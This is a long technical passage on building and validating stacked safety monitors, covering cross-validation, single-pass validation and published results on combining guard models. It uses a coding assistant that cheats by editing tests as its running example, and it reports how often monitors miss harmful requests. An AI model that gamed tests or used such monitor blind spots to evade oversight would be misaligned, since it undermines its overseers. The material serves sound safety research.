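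A linear probe fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, needs only one fit. Its predictions on the training set have the form $\hat y = Hy$, where the matrix $H$ depends on the activations and the penalty but not on the labels. The error the probe would make on example $i$ if that example were left out is

$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1-H_{ii}}.$$

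If a cheating answer with label 1 has an in-sample score of 0.9 and $H_{ii}=0.5$, its held-out score is 0.8. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) extends this shortcut to folds within folds. The shortcut is not exact for logistic regression or neural networks, which have to be retrained.

### Why testing the whole stack needs a second layer of folds

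Suppose a developer has out-of-fold scores for ten folds and wants to test the combiner as well. If they train the combiner on the scores from nine folds and test it on the tenth, information about the test fold's labels leaks into training. For example, when fold 2 is the test fold, the combiner trains on the scores in fold 1. Those scores came from base models trained on folds 2 to 10, so they depend on the labels in fold 2.

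The base model from the last section, which always predicts the share of cheats in its training data, is an extreme example. Its leave-one-out scores for 50 cheating and 50 honest answers separate the two classes perfectly, so a combiner trained on 90 of these scores classifies the other ten correctly. On new answers, the base model predicts 0.5 every time, so the monitor can do no better than chance.

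In *Memory-Based Shallow Parsing*, Tjong Kim Sang described this leak in a system that marks phrases in text in two passes, where the second pass takes the first pass's output as input. He fixed it by building the second pass's training data without the test fold. Ten-fold testing then requires ten nine-fold cross-validations, one for each test fold. In the example with constant predictions, if five of the ten test answers are cheats, a base model trained on the other 90 predicts 0.5 for all ten. The combiner then gives all ten the same verdict and gets half right, which is the correct estimate of its accuracy.

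For ten folds, each base model needs the following training runs:

| Folds left out | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 45 | Scores for training the combiner in each test round |
| One | 10 | Scores for the test folds, and for training the final combiner |
| None | 1 | The deployed base model |

The first row has 45 models, not 90, because a model trained without folds 3 and 7 can be used when either is the test fold. Cao and Stringer give the general count for the first two rows as $K(K+1)/2$. If fine-tuning a classifier takes six hours, the 56 runs take two weeks on one machine, whereas a probe on stored activations may need only minutes. A system with a third level would need another layer of folds.

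A separate test set takes much less compute, since the stack then needs only 11 training runs per base model. It also measures the monitor that the developer will deploy. Nested folds test ten other stacks, each built from 90% of the data, so the result describes the procedure's average performance. Cao and Stringer also cite a proof that one run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. They speed up a method that repeats the nested procedure to get a range for the error. With the suggested 200 repetitions and ten folds, that method would take 11,000 training runs.

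Economists who estimate causal effects have tried skipping the second layer of cross-validation. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) fits one combiner to the out-of-fold predictions and then uses its output for the same examples, a method it calls short-stacking. In the paper's simulations, short-stacking sometimes did better than full stacking in small to moderate samples. *ddml* (2023), which describes software for the method, warns that short-stacking is more prone to overfitting.

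The one-layer shortcut is a reasonable way to train a monitor's combiner when it has only a few weights. Error rates measured on the same scores would still be too low, and more so for a flexible combiner. Ahrens and colleagues also recommend repeating the procedure with new random folds to see how stable the result is, and a developer can check the combiner's weights in this way.

### When examples depend on each other

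Random folds don't give valid held-out predictions when related answers end up on both sides of a split. Suppose the labelled data contain ten solutions to each of 100 programming tasks. With five random folds, the model that scores a solution has trained on average on about seven of the other nine solutions to the same task. Placing all ten solutions to a task in the same fold prevents this.

The developer should group the data by what will be new after deployment. If the monitor will be used on new tasks from the same programmers, the developer should group by task. If it will be used on new programmers, the developer should put all of each programmer's answers in one fold. Grouping more broadly than necessary makes the monitor look worse than it will be, because the models trained during cross-validation lack information that the deployed monitor will have.

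#### Leaving out a whole study or dataset

Ren, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-study Learning for Generalist and Specialist Predictions*, examined the choice of folds for stacking across several medical or environmental studies. In their simplest example there are two studies with different averages, each base model predicts the average of one study, and the goal is to predict outcomes in a third. Let the variance be 1 both between studies and within them, with 100 examples per study and equal weights for the two base models. The expected squared errors are then:

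| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| True error in a new study | 2.51 |
| Estimate that reuses the training data | 1.50 |
| Estimate with five folds inside each study | 1.51 |
| Estimate that leaves out a whole study | 3.01 |

Splitting each study into folds is barely better than reusing the data. It stops an example from influencing its own prediction, but each test example still comes from a study that supplied a base model. Leaving out a whole study gives an estimate that is too high, because the prediction then relies on only one study while the final model uses two, which is an extreme case of the retraining mismatch.

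In a simulation with 20 studies, Ren and colleagues found that leaving out whole studies gave estimates with a smaller average bias than the other methods, but more variability. The choice of folds also affects the weights in a stacked model. In a simulated collection of three large studies, one of which followed a different pattern from the others, the stacked model was close to the best possible one when whole studies were left out, but far from it when the folds were made within studies.

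Detectors of malicious prompts show a similar gap. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested probes on the activations of four language models, including the one discussed in the last section. The AUROC was above 0.99 for all four with random folds, but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when the test dataset was left out of training. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the source dataset. A separate classifier identified the source from the activations with 89% accuracy.

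Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by less than two percentage points. Grouped folds can therefore help the developer detect the problem and let the combiner train on more realistic errors from each base model, but they don't improve the base models.

If the training and test prompts come from the same collections, the test measures generalisation only within those collections. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) fits a safety correction on about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and tests it on the other 40%. It describes the result as generalisation within the benchmarks only. Different datasets can also contain duplicates of the same examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors that removes duplicates across datasets before holding out whole datasets.

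#### Neighbours in time

Labels sometimes depend on later events. Suppose an answer from the coding assistant counts as bad if a reviewer reverts the code within two weeks, and one fold contains all the answers from March. Reviews in March affect the labels of late-February answers, and reviews in early April affect the labels of both late-March and April answers. A single review that uncovers a repeated fault could therefore set labels in both the fold and the training data.

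Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed for financial data in 2017, removes training examples whose labelling periods overlap with the test fold's. Here the developer would drop the last two weeks of February and the first two weeks of April when training the models that score March. An embargo also removes later examples just after the fold, in case effects linger. With 1,000 answers in time order, a 5% embargo drops 50.

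Even with purging, cross-validation can train a model on data from after the period it scores. For example, the models that score March still train on answers from May, which a monitor running in March could not have had.

### Two limits for neural monitors

#### Fold models do not share coordinates

Two neural networks can compute the same scores with their hidden units in a different order. Take a small network with hidden activations $h=\phi(Wx)$ and score $v^\top h$, where $\phi$ acts on each number separately. For any matrix $P$ that reorders the units,

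$$(Pv)^\top \phi(PWx) = v^\top P^\top P\,\phi(Wx) = v^\top \phi(Wx).$$

The score is unchanged, but the activations are now $Ph$. Suppose unit 12 responds to edited test files in one fold model and unit 40 does in another. Both models may give a cheating answer a score of 0.8, and the combiner can use either score in the same way. A probe that gives unit 12 a large weight would work on the first model but not on the second, where unit 12 responds to something unrelated.

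A developer can pool the scores from separately trained fold models but should not pool their activations to train one probe, because the models' activation coordinates may differ. But classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same coordinates, and light fine-tuning may leave them close. To check whether they are close enough, the developer can train a probe on one fold model's activations and test it on another's.

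A probe that reads a frozen model, such as the monitored system, does not have this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained all its probes this way, so the inputs had the same meaning in every fold. When the probe reads a fine-tuned classifier, the developer can treat the classifier and probe as a single base model, train new copies of both in each round, and pass only the probe's scores to the combiner. Holdout stacking also works because it uses only one classifier.

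Scores from different folds may not be on the same scale, so they need to be checked before pooling. A fold model trained without one large dataset of cheating answers may score everything lower than the other models do. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the best threshold varied widely with the dataset left out. The developer can compare average scores and error rates across folds, and adjust the scales if these differ.

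#### Fine-tuning folds do not cover pretraining

Leaving an answer out of fine-tuning does not remove its influence if the pretraining data contained it. Holding out folds from pretraining as well would take $K$ pretraining runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

A prompted model isn't trained on the developer's data, so it gives an answer the same score whichever fold the answer is in, and cross-validation can't make that score held-out. For both kinds of monitor, answers collected after the pretrained model's training data cutoff are a safer source of held-out scores, provided the developer didn't also use them to write the prompt.

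### What the Super Learner result promises

van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, proved that K-fold stacking does nearly as well as the best combiner in a chosen family. They compare the combiner that it selects with an "oracle", the combiner that someone who knew the true distribution of the data would pick from the same family.

Let $R_K(g)$ be the excess squared error of combiner $g$, meaning its expected squared error on new data minus that of the best possible predictor, averaged over the $K$ sets of fold models. If $\hat g$ is the combiner with the lowest squared error on the out-of-fold scores and $\mathcal G$ is the family, then for every $\delta>0$ there is a constant $C(\delta)$ such that

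$$\mathbb{E}\,R_K(\hat g)\ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\min_{g\in\mathcal G}R_K(g)\ +\ C(\delta)\,\frac{K\log n}{n}.$$

The last term accounts for choosing the combiner from data, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. If the family includes combiners that copy a single base model, then with a large enough sample the stack performs about as well as the best base model or better.

The paper's experiments support this. On four simulated problems with 200 training examples each, the stack's overall squared error was 0.19 times that of a simple linear regression, compared with 0.38 for the best single method. To test the stack on real data, van der Laan and colleagues used an outer layer of ten folds. On HIV drug resistance, the stack's error was 13% lower than that of the best single method, and on diabetes it matched the best one. They caution against reading the weights as a ranking of the base models,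 because similar base models make the weights unstable.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The examples are independent and come from one distribution.
- The inputs, labels and predictions are bounded, which holds for labels of 0 or 1 and scores between 0 and 1.
- The family is a finite grid of combiners whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

The theorem also concerns fold models, which train on $(1-1/K)n$ examples. Extending it to base models retrained on all $n$ examples requires $K$ to grow slowly with $n$.

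The result doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular monitor, because it doesn't specify the size of $C(\delta)$. With ten folds, $K\log n/n$ is 0.069 for 1,000 answers and 0.0012 for 100,000. A monitor that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for a stack trained on 1,000 answers. A low squared error also doesn't guarantee a low miss rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because that miss rate depends on a small number of extreme scores. The result applies only to new answers from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

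## Does a single pass over the data give a valid held-out signal?

A single pass gives valid held-out scores if each base model scores an answer before training on it, and if the earlier answers carry no special information about that answer. A single pass takes one training run per base model, compared with six for five-fold cross-validation, and never uses later answers to score earlier ones. The drawback is that each score comes from a slightly different version of the base model, and the earliest versions have had very little training.

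### Predict, store, train

The developer puts the $n$ labelled answers in random order. For each answer $t$, from the first to the last:

1. The base model $f_{t-1}$, which has trained on answers 1 to $t-1$, scores answer $t$.
2. The developer stores the score $f_{t-1}(x_t)$ with the label $y_t$ as a training example for the combiner.
3. The base model trains on answer $t$ and becomes $f_t$.

The stored scores are single-pass predictions. If the stacked monitor has several base models, each goes through the answers once, and the combiner trains on their stored scores. The deployed monitor uses the final version of each base model. In practice, neural networks train on small batches, so each base model scores a whole batch before training on any of it.

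The idea comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, who introduced the prequential approach to statistics in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). The name combines "predictive" and "sequential". A weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain every evening builds up a record of forecasts and outcomes. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), argue that the forecaster should be judged only on that record, not on the method that produced the forecasts. The main rule, which Dawid calls "no peeping" in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is that each forecast must come before its outcome.

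*Prequential Analysis*, a NeurIPS tutorial, points out an advantage of a single pass over cross-validation. In cross-validation, two answers can each have a label that affects the other's score. This mutual influence is why the base model, which always predicts the share of cheats in its training data, separated the two classes perfectly. In a single pass, each label affects only the scores of later answers, so the perfect separation disappears when the answers are in random order.

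Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), used the same procedure to estimate error rates and named it progressive validation. A learner trains on an initial set, then predicts each test example before adding it to the training data. They tried it on artificial data in which one of many yes-or-no features always equalled the label. The learner discarded every feature that contradicted an example and took a majority vote of the rest. With five initial examples and ten test examples, progressive validation produced a more accurate model, and a better estimate of its error, than training on nine examples and testing on ten others. The problem suits the method unusually well, because accuracy stays near 50% until only a few features remain and then climbs quickly to 100%.

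### Why the scores are valid

Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on answer $t$, a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. Let $R(f)$ be the true risk of model $f$, meaning its expected loss on a new answer. Once the first $t-1$ answers are known, the model $f_{t-1}$ is fixed. If answer $t$ is an independent draw from the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_t \mid \text{answers } 1,\dots,t-1\right] = R(f_{t-1}).$$

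The difference $D_t = R(f_{t-1}) - \ell_t$ therefore has mean zero given the past. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale difference sequence. Its terms can depend on each other, since each answer changes the next model, but the usual proof for independent terms still works with small changes. Given the past, $D_t$ lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_t} \mid \text{past}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Multiplying these bounds over the $n$ steps and applying Markov's inequality gives

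$$P\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n R(f_{t-1}) - \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell_t \ \ge\ \varepsilon\right) \ \le\ e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon} \ =\ e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for } \lambda = 4\varepsilon.$$

This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% margin of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

which is about 0.012 for 10,000 answers. If the base model gave wrong verdicts on 11% of the answers during the pass, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the average true error of the models in the sequence was below 12.2%.

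The proof holds for any training method, so it covers neural networks as well as linear probes. *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2001) likewise derives error bounds from the run of any online learner, meaning one that processes examples in sequence. The margin is the same as for a separate test set of 10,000 answers, even though the answers here are also used for training. For K-fold cross-validation, Blum and colleagues proved only the margin of a test set the size of one fold, which is 0.039 for ten folds. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the K-fold estimate is more accurate than a test on a single fold, but not by how much.

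For a miss rate, $n$ is the number of cheating answers, so with 500 cheats among the 10,000 answers, the margin is 0.055. The margin also grows if the developer makes several passes with different training settings and keeps the best one. Covering 50 passes at once means allowing each pass's margin to fail with a probability of only 0.05/50, which raises the margin for 10,000 answers from 0.012 to 0.019.

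### Which model the error rate describes

The bound covers the average risk of the models $f_0, \dots, f_{n-1}$, but the developer deploys $f_n$. Suppose the error at step $t$ is

$$0.10 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt t}.$$

The error starts high, reaches 0.15 at step 100 and ends at 0.105 after 10,000 steps. Its average over the whole pass is 0.110. Leaving out the early steps brings the average closer to the final error but makes it less precise, because it includes fewer answers. Another option is to keep every step and weight step $t$ in proportion to $t$.

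| Steps in the average | Average error | 95% margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, equal weights | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.122 |
| All 10,000, weights proportional to $t$ | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.121 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.106 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.144 |

The first three choices are almost equally good here. Using only the last 1,000 steps removes nearly all the bias but gives a much wider margin. With a steeper learning curve, or many more answers, leaving out early steps would help more.

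Real learning curves can be much steeper. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained image classifiers that predicted each new batch before training on it. On CIFAR-100, one network misclassified about 23,100 of the 50,000 training images (46%) during the sequence, while the final network misclassified 32.0% of separate test images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, another network's error rate averaged 39% during the sequence and finished at 29.1%.

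The sums in the table are upper limits for the final model only if its error is no higher than the corresponding average. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. If a faulty last batch raised the error from 0.10 to 0.50, the average over 10,000 steps would not change, because it includes no test of the model after that batch.

Blum and colleagues avoid the problem by deploying the whole sequence of models. For each new input, their final classifier picks one of the models at random and returns its prediction, so its true error equals the average that the bound covers. Picking one model at the start and keeping it would lose this guarantee, since that model could be one of the worst. They also allow averaging the models' predictions if the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label. But storing thousands of versions of a fine-tuned language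 model is impractical. For a stacked monitor, it is simpler to deploy the final base models and measure their error rates on a separate calibration set.

### Why early scores matter more to the combiner

Poor early scores raise the average error by a limited amount, and the developer can see them on the learning curve. But they also change the combiner's weights, which affect every score the deployed monitor gives. In the example above, the average error was 0.131 over the first 1,000 steps and 0.108 over the rest, so a combiner trained on all the scores underestimates the base model's current reliability.

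The scale of the scores can also change during the pass. For example, a base model might score every answer low until it has trained on enough cheating answers. In the first half of the pass it gives cheating answers 0.3 and honest ones 0.1, and in the second half it gives them 0.8 and 0.4. It ranks the answers perfectly within each half, with an AUROC of 1. When the developer pools the halves, honest answers from the second half score higher than cheating answers from the first, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. The combiner then gives too little weight to a base model that ranks perfectly at deployment.

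Overconfident early mistakes are another problem if the combiner takes log-odds as inputs. For a logistic combiner with one input $z$ and weight $w$, each example pushes the weight during training by an amount proportional to

$$\big(y - \sigma(wz)\big)\,z.$$

At $w=1$, an honest answer that an early model mistakenly scored at 0.999 pushes the weight down by 6.9, while a cheating answer scored at 0.9 pushes it up by 0.22. One such mistake therefore offsets about 31 correct scores of 0.9.

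Recalibrating the base model during the pass reduces both problems. Bornschein and colleagues multiply the network's outputs by a scale factor before turning them into probabilities. They evaluate the network on each new batch, then use the batch to make one small adjustment to the scale factor, and then train the network on it. No prediction depends on its own label, and the adjustment takes almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, it reduced the total log-loss of a ResNet-50 network (the sum of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to each correct label) from 2.33 million to 2.27 million.

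The developer can also drop the early scores from the combiner's training data. To decide how many to drop, the developer can fit the combiner on the last half of the scores and again on the last quarter. If the base model's weight is clearly higher in the second fit, its scores were still improving, and the developer should drop more of the early ones. With few labels, the two fits may differ by chance, so the developer should compare them over several random orders of the data.

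### What breaks validity

The proof relies on answer $t$ being a fresh draw given the answers before it. Several common ways of training a model violate this.

#### More than one epoch

An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and many classifiers train for several. By the second epoch, the base model has already trained on every answer, so any new scores are in-sample. The first-epoch scores remain valid because the developer stored them before the model trained on those answers. But they came from less-trained versions of the model, so the combiner's weights may not suit a model deployed after three epochs.

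#### Sorted or balanced data

Some training schedules, called curricula, begin with easy examples and move on to hard ones. If the coding assistant's easy tasks come first, the early losses measure performance only on easy tasks, and the later losses measure how a model with little training on hard tasks performs on them. Neither may match the error rate on the mix of tasks the deployed monitor will handle.

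Balancing the labels with a fixed order can also make held-out scores misleading. If the developer alternates cheating and honest answers, beginning with a cheat, the order makes each label predictable. After the first answer, a base model that always predicts the share of cheats so far gives every cheating answer exactly 0.5 and every honest answer more than 0.5. Its scores separate the classes perfectly, although it ignores the answers. Drawing the order at random prevents this.

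#### Repeated examples

Related answers are still a problem when the data comes in random order. If each programming task has ten solutions, only one in ten comes from a task that is new to the base model. As with grouped folds, the developer can keep the solutions to each task together and score all ten before training on any of them. The tasks can still come in random order.

#### Drift

If the coding assistant changes over time, the expected loss at step $t$ is the model's expected error on the kind of answers the assistant was giving at that step. The martingale argument still works with this definition, so the average loss remains a sound summary of past performance. Dawid and Vovk likewise show that several of their tests of forecasts are valid for any joint distribution of the outcomes.

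However, an average over the past may be a poor guide to current performance. If an update to the assistant after answer 9,000 raises the monitor's error from 10% to 30%, the average over 10,000 answers is only 12%. Shuffling the answers would hide the change, because every part of the pass would contain the same mixture of old and new answers. When the developer suspects drift, it is better to keep the answers in time order and compare recent losses with older ones.

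### Scoring a block before training on it

Developers who want to train for several epochs can process the data in blocks. They train a base model to completion on the answers so far, score the next block, add that block to the training data, and repeat. Each round can use as many epochs as necessary because the training data excludes the answers the model will score.

Blocks that double in size keep the amount of training low. With 16,000 answers, the developer can train on the first 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, score the next block each time, and finish by training on all 16,000. The five training sets contain 31,000 answers in total, about twice as many as the last one alone. Five-fold cross-validation followed by training on all 16,000 would process 80,000. The first 1,000 answers receive no valid score, and more than half of the scores come from a model trained on half of the data.

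The model can keep training and revisit earlier examples, which is called replay, instead of starting from scratch for each block. The stored scores remain valid because the model scored each example before first training on it. To avoid keeping a large dataset in memory, Bornschein and colleagues read old examples from disk through several pointers that move forward through the data and jump back to the start at random. When they limited replay to a small buffer of examples, results were much worse.

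For a given amount of computation, this approach usually had a lower total log-loss than training from scratch on successive blocks, except on CIFAR-100 with very large computing budgets. The final networks were generally less accurate than networks trained in the ordinary way. Test error was 32.0%, against 28.1% with ordinary training, for one network on CIFAR-100, and 29.1% against 28.7% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One network on CIFAR-10 did better with sequential training, at 5.8% against 6.9%. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arises because networks trained first on some of the data and then on all of it can generalise less well than networks trained on all of it from the start, and they knew of no reliable remedy for this.

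A developer can use the sequential model only to produce scores for the combiner, and deploy a separate model trained normally on all the data. This brings back the retraining mismatch of cross-validation, which may be larger here because the two models were also trained differently.

### Choosing between base models with rolling validation

The losses from a single pass can also help a developer choose between two designs for a base model. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, calls this rolling validation. For design $r$, let $f_i^{(r)}$ be the model after $i$ examples. The developer adds up its losses on the next example,

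$$\Xi_{r,n} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{i+1} - f_i^{(r)}(x_{i+1})\right)^2,$$

and picks the design with the smaller sum. Lei proves that this picks the better design with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. In his setting, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, each label is $f^*(x)$ plus noise that has mean zero and doesn't depend on $x$, and the predictions are bounded. He makes two further assumptions:

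- **Model quality.** Let $\psi_{r,i}$ be the expected squared difference between $f_i^{(r)}$ and $f^*$ on a new example. Design 1 is better, in the sense that for some $0 \le a_2 \le a_1 \le 1$, the largest limiting value of $n^{a_1}\psi_{1,n}$ is below the smallest limiting value of $n^{a_2}\psi_{2,n}$, and the latter quantity stays bounded.
- **Stability.** Replacing any one of the first $i$ examples changes the prediction of design $r$ by a root-mean-square amount of at most a constant times $i^{-b_r}$, given the examples up to the replaced one. The exponents must satisfy $b_1 > \tfrac12 + a_2 - \tfrac{a_1}{2}$ and $b_2 > \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a_2}{2}$.

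If both designs improve at the rate $1/\sqrt{i}$, for example, both stability exponents must exceed 3/4. After 10,000 examples, replacing one of them must then change a prediction by no more than about 0.001, up to the constant. A method that works like an average changes by about $1/i$, well within the limit. In that case the difference between the two sums grows like $\sqrt n$ while the random noise grows only slightly faster than $n^{1/4}$, so comparing the sums eventually identifies the better design.

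Even in simple linear regression, ordinary K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can choose a slightly overfitted model over the best one, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the data grow. Lei finds it somewhat unexpected that rolling validation avoids this problem, since, like leave-one-out, it tests each fitted model on one example.

The theorem has limits when applied to monitors. When labels are 0 or 1, the noise depends on the input, because labels vary less in clear cases than in borderline ones. This is probably a minor gap, since the proof seems to need only that the noise has mean zero given the input and bounded variance. The stability condition is harder to establish. Lei gives examples where stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks in small steps and is the standard method, meets this condition under regularity assumptions, but a fine-tuned language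 model may not satisfy those assumptions. The theorem also shows that the choice of design is increasingly likely to be right, but it does not give the chosen design's error rate.

A design that starts badly and finishes well can still have the higher equal-weight sum of losses long after it has become the better design. Suppose a probe's excess error falls like $i^{-1/4}$, a fine-tuned classifier's falls like $i^{-1/2}$, and the classifier overtakes the probe after 1,000 examples. Without noise, the classifier has the lower sum only after about 5,060 examples, because its sum includes its high early losses. Lei therefore also studies a version that multiplies the loss at step $i$ by $i^\xi$. With $\xi=1$, the classifier has the lower sum after about 1,850 examples.

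The consistency result holds for any $\xi \ge 0$. Lei recommends $\xi=1$ as a rule of thumb, since the accuracy of the choice usually improves most as $\xi$ increases from 0 to 1 and changes little from 1 to 3. Exponentially growing weights would give real influence to only a small, fixed number of recent examples, making the result too noisy.

### One split, K-fold or a single pass?

In the table, "one split" means the holdout stacking described earlier.

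| | One split | K-fold | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs per base model | 1 | $K+1$ | 1, or the equivalent of about 2 with doubling blocks |
| Data for the deployed base models | The training part only | All | All |
| Data for the combiner | The held-out part only | All | All except the early scores that the developer drops |
| Match to the deployed base models | Exact | Close: with five folds, the scoring models train on 80% of the data | Poor at first, close by the end |
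| Conditions for valid scores | The training part has no related answers | The other folds have no related answers | The earlier data have no related answers, the model scores before it trains, and the order does not reveal labels |

One split is better when labels are plentiful, or when the combiner must learn from exactly the base models that the monitor will use. It also places no conditions on the training method. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that a split reduces the training data, which is a problem because safety datasets are often small.

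K-fold suits small datasets and base models that train quickly. With 1,000 labelled answers and a linear probe, the extra training runs take little time, and every answer gets a score from a probe trained on most of the data. In a single pass over the same answers, half of the scores would come from probes trained on fewer than 500 answers.

A single pass works best when the dataset is large and the base models take a lot of compute to train, particularly if they would train for only one epoch anyway. With 100,000 answers, the developer can drop the first 20,000 scores and still have 80,000 for the combiner. A single pass also suits a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. When reviewers label new answers, the monitor's original scores for them are already held out, so the developer can add them to the combiner's training data without extra training runs for the base models.

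## How well do second-level monitors work?

In published tests, a learned combiner usually does slightly better than the best single model, while fixed rules for combining monitors often do no better than the best single monitor. The gain from combining depends largely on how much the base models' mistakes differ.

### Predicting another model's errors

*DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gave an early general account of training one model to predict where another will be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove, as opposed to noise in the labels.

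The error predictor estimates the expected loss of a model $f$ at a particular input $x$:

$$R(f,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y, f(x)) \mid X = x\right].$$

If the labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor has some expected loss at $x$, written $A(x)$. The excess risk, $R(f,x) - A(x)$, is the part that could be removed. DEUP trains a model $e(x)$ to estimate $R(f,x)$, then subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise:

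$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

Suppose 70% of reviewers would label one of the coding assistant's answers as cheating, and the monitor gives it a score of 0.4. The expected squared error is 0.30, of which 0.21 comes from disagreement between reviewers and 0.09 from the monitor's mistake. The monitor gives 0.5 to another answer, which every reviewer would label as cheating. The expected error there is only 0.25, but all of it is avoidable. A developer choosing which answers to study for the next version of the monitor should therefore start with the second answer, even though its total error is lower.

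The developer can estimate the noise by collecting several independent labels for the same answer and measuring how much they vary. When they have no repeated labels, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero, which makes $u(x)$ an overestimate. $u(x)$ can still rank answers correctly if the noise is about the same for all of them.

Many other methods measure uncertainty by how much several models disagree. If all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the uncertainty looks low. DEUP learns from recorded errors, so it can detect mistakes that the models share.

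Those errors must be measured on held-out data. With a fixed dataset, Lahlou and colleagues record the trained model's loss on each example in a separate validation set and fit the error predictor to those losses. When new data keep arriving, they instead record the loss on each new example before the model trains on it. If there are too few new examples at first, they get the initial errors by splitting the data they already have, much as in K-fold cross-validation.

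A model's recorded errors go out of date when it retrains. For example, a monitor may do badly on answers in a new programming language until it trains on a few of them, and its old errors are then a misleading guide to how well it handles such answers. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that describe the model's current training data, such as how many similar examples it contains and how much several models trained on it disagree.

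One test of DEUP used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. To obtain held-out errors, the experiment left whole classes out of training, so that the left-out images, like the house numbers, would be unfamiliar to the classifier. DEUP predicted the size of the classifier's errors on the house numbers better than four other methods did. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual errors, compared with 0.381 for the best of the other methods, an ensemble of networks. DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.933.

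More recent monitors apply the same idea to a simpler target. CorrectGuard, the 2026 guardrail study by Faulkner and colleagues, estimates the probability that a verdict is correct. One minus that probability is $R(f,x)$ when the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. This estimate does not separate label noise from avoidable error, but an operator deciding which verdicts to send to a human reviewer may not need the distinction.

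### Pairs of safety monitors

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, published in September 2026, tests what happens when two monitors share a single limit on false alarms. The monitors score requests to a language model, not its outputs.

The study began with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Gemma-4-31B-IT then responded to each version eight times. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version at least once. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. A monitor is most useful on requests like these, because the model does not refuse them by itself.

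Seven monitors give 21 possible pairs. Four are language models that classify text: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two are trained probes on Gemma's activations, and the seventh, Latent Guard, compares those activations with average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat. At these thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard missed the fewest of the 344 requests (153) and Llama Guard 3 the most (321).

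The study combined each pair of monitors in two ways. The either-flags rule flags a request if at least one monitor does. Rank averaging replaces each score with its rank among the scores of the harmless requests, and flags a request if the average of the pair's two ranks is high enough. Both rules are fixed in advance, so there is no combiner to train. The table shows how many of the 344 requests each of five pairs missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

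| Pair | Each monitor alone | Either flags | Either flags, if misses were independent | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 177 and 153 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| WildGuard and attention probe | 177 and 259 | 205 | 186 | 194 |
| Qwen3Guard and linear probe | 245 and 270 | 274 | 269 | 225 |
| Linear probe and attention probe | 270 and 259 | 276 | 261 | 232 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 321 and 153 | 216 | 216 | 305 |

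WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard was the best pair under both rules. Under the either-flags rule, it missed 163 requests, ten more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. No pair using that rule beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

#### Why the either-flags rule gained so little

Overlapping misses explain only part of this result. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed more of the same requests than independent monitors would have, but by at most 23 requests. Even if the misses had been independent, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

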